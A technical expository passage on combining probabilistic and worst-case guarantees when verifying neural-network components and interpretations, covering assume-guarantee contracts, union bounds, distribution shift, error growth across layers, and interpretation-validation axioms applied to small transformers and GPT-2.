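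Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, put the probability inside the assumption and the guarantee instead. They build both from chance constraints, which require a condition to hold with at least a given probability. A system either meets a chance constraint or it doesn't, so the ordinary definitions of satisfaction and refinement still apply. For example, a module that guarantees an error of at most 0.1 with probability at least 0.99 can feed a module that assumes the same error bound with probability at least 0.95.

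When two modules are joined, the second module's contract has to hold for every input distribution that meets its assumption, but a sampling test covers only one. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues check their contracts by solving optimisation problems for linear systems with random noise, such as models of aircraft power supply. These algorithms don't apply directly to neural networks, which are not linear.

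In this approach, each probability refers to a single moment. For example, a room's temperature should be comfortable with a confidence above 80% at any time of day. If someone checked a room that just met the 80% level every hour, and the results were independent, they would find it uncomfortable at least once on 99.5% of days.

### Adding up failure rates

A chain of modules has the same problem. Suppose there are 12 modules, one for each layer of GPT-2 small, and each fails on 1% of inputs. Let F₁ to F₁₂ be the sets of inputs on which each module fails. The chain is safe if no module fails, so its failure rate is at most

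Pr(F₁ or F₂ or … or F₁₂) ≤ Pr(F₁) + Pr(F₂) + … + Pr(F₁₂) = 12 × 1% = 12%

If 12 modules each fail on 1% of inputs, the union bound limits the share of inputs on which any module fails to 12%. This can be too high because the sum counts an input twice if two modules fail on it. The actual share is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11.4%, if the failures are independent, and 1% if all the modules fail on the same inputs. It reaches 12% when no two modules fail on the same input, for example if there are 100 equally likely inputs and each module fails on a different one.

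The confidence levels also need a union bound. If a researcher bounds each module's failure rate with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the 12 bounds is wrong could be as high as 60%. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of error among the modules keeps the overall confidence at 95%, but each module then needs about 550 samples without a failure, instead of 299, to show a failure rate of at most 1%.

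A bound of 12% may be too loose. To get the whole chain down to 1%, each module's failure rate has to be at most about 0.083%, and showing that takes about 6,600 clean samples. Testing the assembled chain directly would take 299. For a probabilistic contract, testing modules separately therefore makes sense mainly when nobody can run the whole system or when engineers want to replace modules without retesting everything.

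### Inputs that the module never saw in testing

The union bound assumes that each failure rate applies to the inputs the module will receive. If a researcher tests module 5 on the full model's activations but then feeds it the output of four circuits, the module's failure rate may differ.

As before, let P be the test distribution and Q the actual one. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of inputs. It equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all inputs. The module's failures F are one such set, so

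Q(F) ≤ P(F) + TV(P, Q)

A module that fails on 1% of test inputs could fail on up to 6% of the inputs it actually receives if the total variation distance between the two input distributions is 0.05. For 12 such modules, the union bound on the probability that at least one fails rises from 12% to 72%.

This bound can be very loose. In the earlier example, where the share of necklace sentences rises from one in eight to one in two, the total variation distance is 0.375, so the bound allows a failure rate of up to about 37.6%. The earlier bound, w × p, gives the true rate of 0.5%, but only the total variation bound still applies when the module receives inputs that the test could never produce.

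For activations, even the total variation bound may be useless. Suppose a test used 1,000 recorded activations, and replacing an earlier layer shifts each of them by 0.001. If none of the shifted activations is in the original list, the total variation distance between the two lists is 1, and the bound allows a failure rate of 100%. The shift might hardly affect the module, but the distance doesn't depend on how close the shifted activations are to the originals.

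The distance is also hard to measure from samples. If a classifier is shown equal numbers of test inputs and actual inputs and labels 60% of them correctly, the distance is at least 0.2. If the classifier can't tell them apart, the distance may still be large, because a better classifier might succeed.

### How tolerances grow

For small shifts in activations, a contract with a tolerance over a region is more useful. Suppose that each of 12 circuits stays within 0.01 of the model component it replaces. Suppose also that each component can at most double an error in its input. Let h be the signal that the original model passes to a component M, and let ĥ be the signal that the chain of circuits passes to the corresponding circuit C. Then

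|C(ĥ) − M(h)| ≤ |C(ĥ) − M(ĥ)| + |M(ĥ) − M(h)| ≤ 0.01 + 2 × |ĥ − h|

The error after each module is therefore at most twice the previous error plus 0.01. Starting from zero, it can grow to 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.15 and so on. After 12 modules, it can reach

0.01 × (2¹² − 1) = 40.95

which is about 41. Half of this comes from the first module, whose error of 0.01 doubles eleven times. To keep the total at 0.5 with equal tolerances, each module would need a tolerance of about 0.00012.

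The total error depends more on how much each component amplifies errors than on the tolerance. The total is at most 0.12 if no component amplifies errors, and at most 0.21 if each amplifies them by a factor of 1.1. If each component at least halves errors, the total stays below 0.02. Doubling is plausible in a transformer because each layer adds its output to its input, so if the output can change by as much as the input, the sum can change by twice as much.

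The actual total may be much smaller than these limits, as with the errors in compact proofs, but a worst-case contract can't rely on that without a proof.

The derivation also needs the contract to hold at ĥ, a signal that the original model may never produce. By the last module, ĥ can be up to 20.47 away from h, so the precondition has to cover a region at least that wide. Alternatively, a researcher can split the error differently:

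|C(ĥ) − M(h)| ≤ |C(ĥ) − C(h)| + |C(h) − M(h)|

The contract then has to hold only on the model's own signals, but the researcher has to limit how much errors are amplified by the circuit rather than by the model.

### Testing an interpretation step by step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, test the steps of an explanation both individually and in sequence. They describe a network as a series of components and its interpretation as a readable program with the same number of steps. An abstraction function αᵢ turns the network's activations after component i into symbols, such as a list of clauses, and a concretization function γᵢ turns the symbols back into activations.

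Let sᵢ be the network's activations after component i, hᵢ the program's step i, and pᵢ the program's state after running steps 1 to i. Their four main axioms each require a condition to hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a distribution D:

- **Component equivalence:** αᵢ(sᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁)). Given the network's own previous state, one step of the program produces the right next state.
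- **Prefix equivalence:** αᵢ(sᵢ) = pᵢ. The program reaches the right state when it runs from the beginning.
- **Component replaceability:** the network's final answer stays the same if hᵢ replaces component i.
- **Prefix replaceability:** the final answer stays the same if the program replaces all of components 1 to i.

An axiom is tested by counting how often its condition fails on test inputs, then calculating an upper confidence bound on the failure rate with the Clopper–Pearson method for binomial data. If no failures occur, this bound is the same one that a sampling contract gives for a single module.

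Component equivalence implies a weak form of prefix equivalence. As long as every step so far has been right, the next step receives exactly the state on which the researchers tested it. The program can therefore go wrong only if some step fails. If each step fails at a rate of at most ε, the union bound limits the failure rate after i steps to i × ε. Because the states match exactly, the bound needs no correction for a change of distribution. It is uninformative once i reaches 1/ε, because the limit is then at least 100%.

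Component replaceability, where replacing any single step preserves the final answer, doesn't imply prefix replaceability, where replacing the first several steps together preserves it. A replacement step can produce the wrong symbols without changing the final answer, and the next replacement would then start from a state that the single-step test never covered. Palumbo and colleagues therefore insist on testing sequences as well as single steps.

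Their main case study is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Each formula has ten clauses and up to five variables, and each clause joins two terms with "or", as in "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)". The network gets 99.76% of test formulas right. According to the interpretation, it works in three steps:

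1. The first layer reads the formula into a list of clauses.
2. In the second layer, 34 neurons evaluate the formula under various assignments.
3. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

The researchers described the neurons in two ways. One uses small decision trees. In the simpler one, a neuron becomes active if the formula is true under at least one of a set of assignments. The table gives upper bounds on the failure rates at 95% confidence.

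| Step | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.18% | 4.18% |
| Evaluate (decision trees) | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.28% | 1.28% |
| Evaluate (simpler version) | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| Answer (after decision trees) | 0.43% | 1.28% | 0.43% | 1.28% |
| Answer (after simpler version) | 0.43% | 0.29% | 0.43% | 0.29% |

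The simpler version describes the neurons less accurately but predicts the network's answers better, so a researcher who looked only at final answers would prefer it.

The union bound is very loose here because most mistakes about individual neurons don't change whether at least one neuron is active. For the version with decision trees, adding the component rates gives 18.6%, but the program disagrees with the network's answer on at most 1.28% of formulas. For the simpler version, the union bound is about 31% and the measured bound is 0.29%.

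Some of these rates depend heavily on the researchers' choices. They got the 0.004% rate for reading clauses by treating "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. If the order counts, the rate is 84.9%. They also count any activation above 0.5 as active, but give an active neuron the value 2 when they translate it back into an activation. Without this boost, replacing the first two steps changes up to 24.9% of answers for the decision trees and 13.5% for the simpler version. The researchers explain that the network sometimes needs several moderately active neurons to reach its answer, and a program that only checks whether any neuron is active doesn't capture this.

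Their other case study is a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, which Nanda and colleagues had interpreted in 2023. The program's intermediate states are continuous numbers, so the researchers had to decide when two states count as equal. When they treated states with the same effect on later steps as equal, the axioms held with no failures, which gives a bound of 0.03%. When they instead rounded the second step's state to one decimal place, equivalence failed on every input.

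### Why the axioms don't amount to a contract

An interpretation that passes all four axioms has a probabilistic guarantee under D, not a guarantee for every input. The 0.004% bound for reading clauses comes from 80,000 test formulas without a mismatch, and it still allows about 37 failures per million formulas. With ten possible terms in each of 20 places, there are up to 10²⁰ formulas. The addition network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could check all of them instead of relying on a confidence bound.

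Part of Palumbo and colleagues' analysis covers every formula. They used the first layer's weights to calculate the minimum attention from a clause's second term to its own clause. This minimum is more than half, except in the first clause, where the rest of the attention goes to an opening bracket that carries no information. This result doesn't prove that the layer reads the clause correctly or that the final answer is right.

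The axioms also compare the network's chosen answer, not its logits. A program could match that answer on every formula while the network's margin is close to zero, so passing the axioms doesn't establish a tolerance δ on the logits.

The translation functions can hide errors too. If αᵢ can be any function, it can do computation that the program leaves out. For example, if the network stores 1/x but the program describes it as storing x, an αᵢ that calculates 1/x makes the two match. Palumbo and colleagues note that allowing only linear maps would expose this error, because 1/x is not a linear function of x.

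Replacing one part at a time can also miss errors in networks with parallel branches. Suppose two branches compute the same thing, and the program describes both incorrectly. If a researcher replaces one branch, the other still supplies the right information, so the final answer doesn't change. The errors appear only when the researcher replaces both. Palumbo and colleagues sketch a stronger axiom that tests every combination of replacements, but say that nobody can evaluate it efficiently in its current form. A model with 12 replaceable parts has 4,096 combinations, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³.

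### A plan for verifying a language model layer by layer

Ladner and Althoff propose a worst-case version of the same idea for whole language models. Their bounds for single autoencoders and transcoders hold only inside boxes built from sampled paraphrases, and an unsampled paraphrase could fall outside. Their plan would close this gap in four steps:

1. Build a region that contains every allowed combination of synonyms in the prompt, and use it as the input set for the first block (one attention layer and one MLP).
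2. Give each later block an input box, based on the sampled activations.
3. Prove that every output a block can produce from its input box lies inside the next block's box.
4. Prove within each box that the autoencoder or transcoder stays within a small δ of the model.

This applies the assume-guarantee rule once per block. The assumption for block k is that its input lies in box k, and the output of block k − 1 must satisfy it. If every proof in step 3 succeeds, every allowed paraphrase stays inside the boxes and satisfies the bounds from step 4.

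Replacement errors don't accumulate in this plan, because the boxes describe the original model's activations and each autoencoder or transcoder is compared with the model separately. For the same reason, the plan doesn't bound the error of a model in which every layer has been replaced. Bounding that error would require boxes wide enough to include the accumulated errors.

Step 3 is the hard one because verifiers overestimate what a block can produce, so its output set often doesn't fit inside the next box, even if the real outputs would. Ladner and Althoff's boxes are also too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Widening them makes step 4 harder, because the proven bounds rise steeply with box size.

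The boxes can also grow from block to block. If each block doubled the width, the box entering the twelfth block would be 2,048 times as wide as the one entering the first. Boxes make this worse because, as in interval bound propagation, they ignore relationships between coordinates, so in the next block the verifier has to cover combinations of values that can't occur.

Ladner and Althoff suggest four remedies: give the verifier more time to tighten its estimate, enlarge the next block's box, retrain parts of the model to make them more robust, and use any improvement in one block to shrink the boxes after it. Enlarging one box may force later ones to grow. Retraining may be the most effective remedy, but the proof would then apply to the retrained model, not the one researchers originally wanted to explain.
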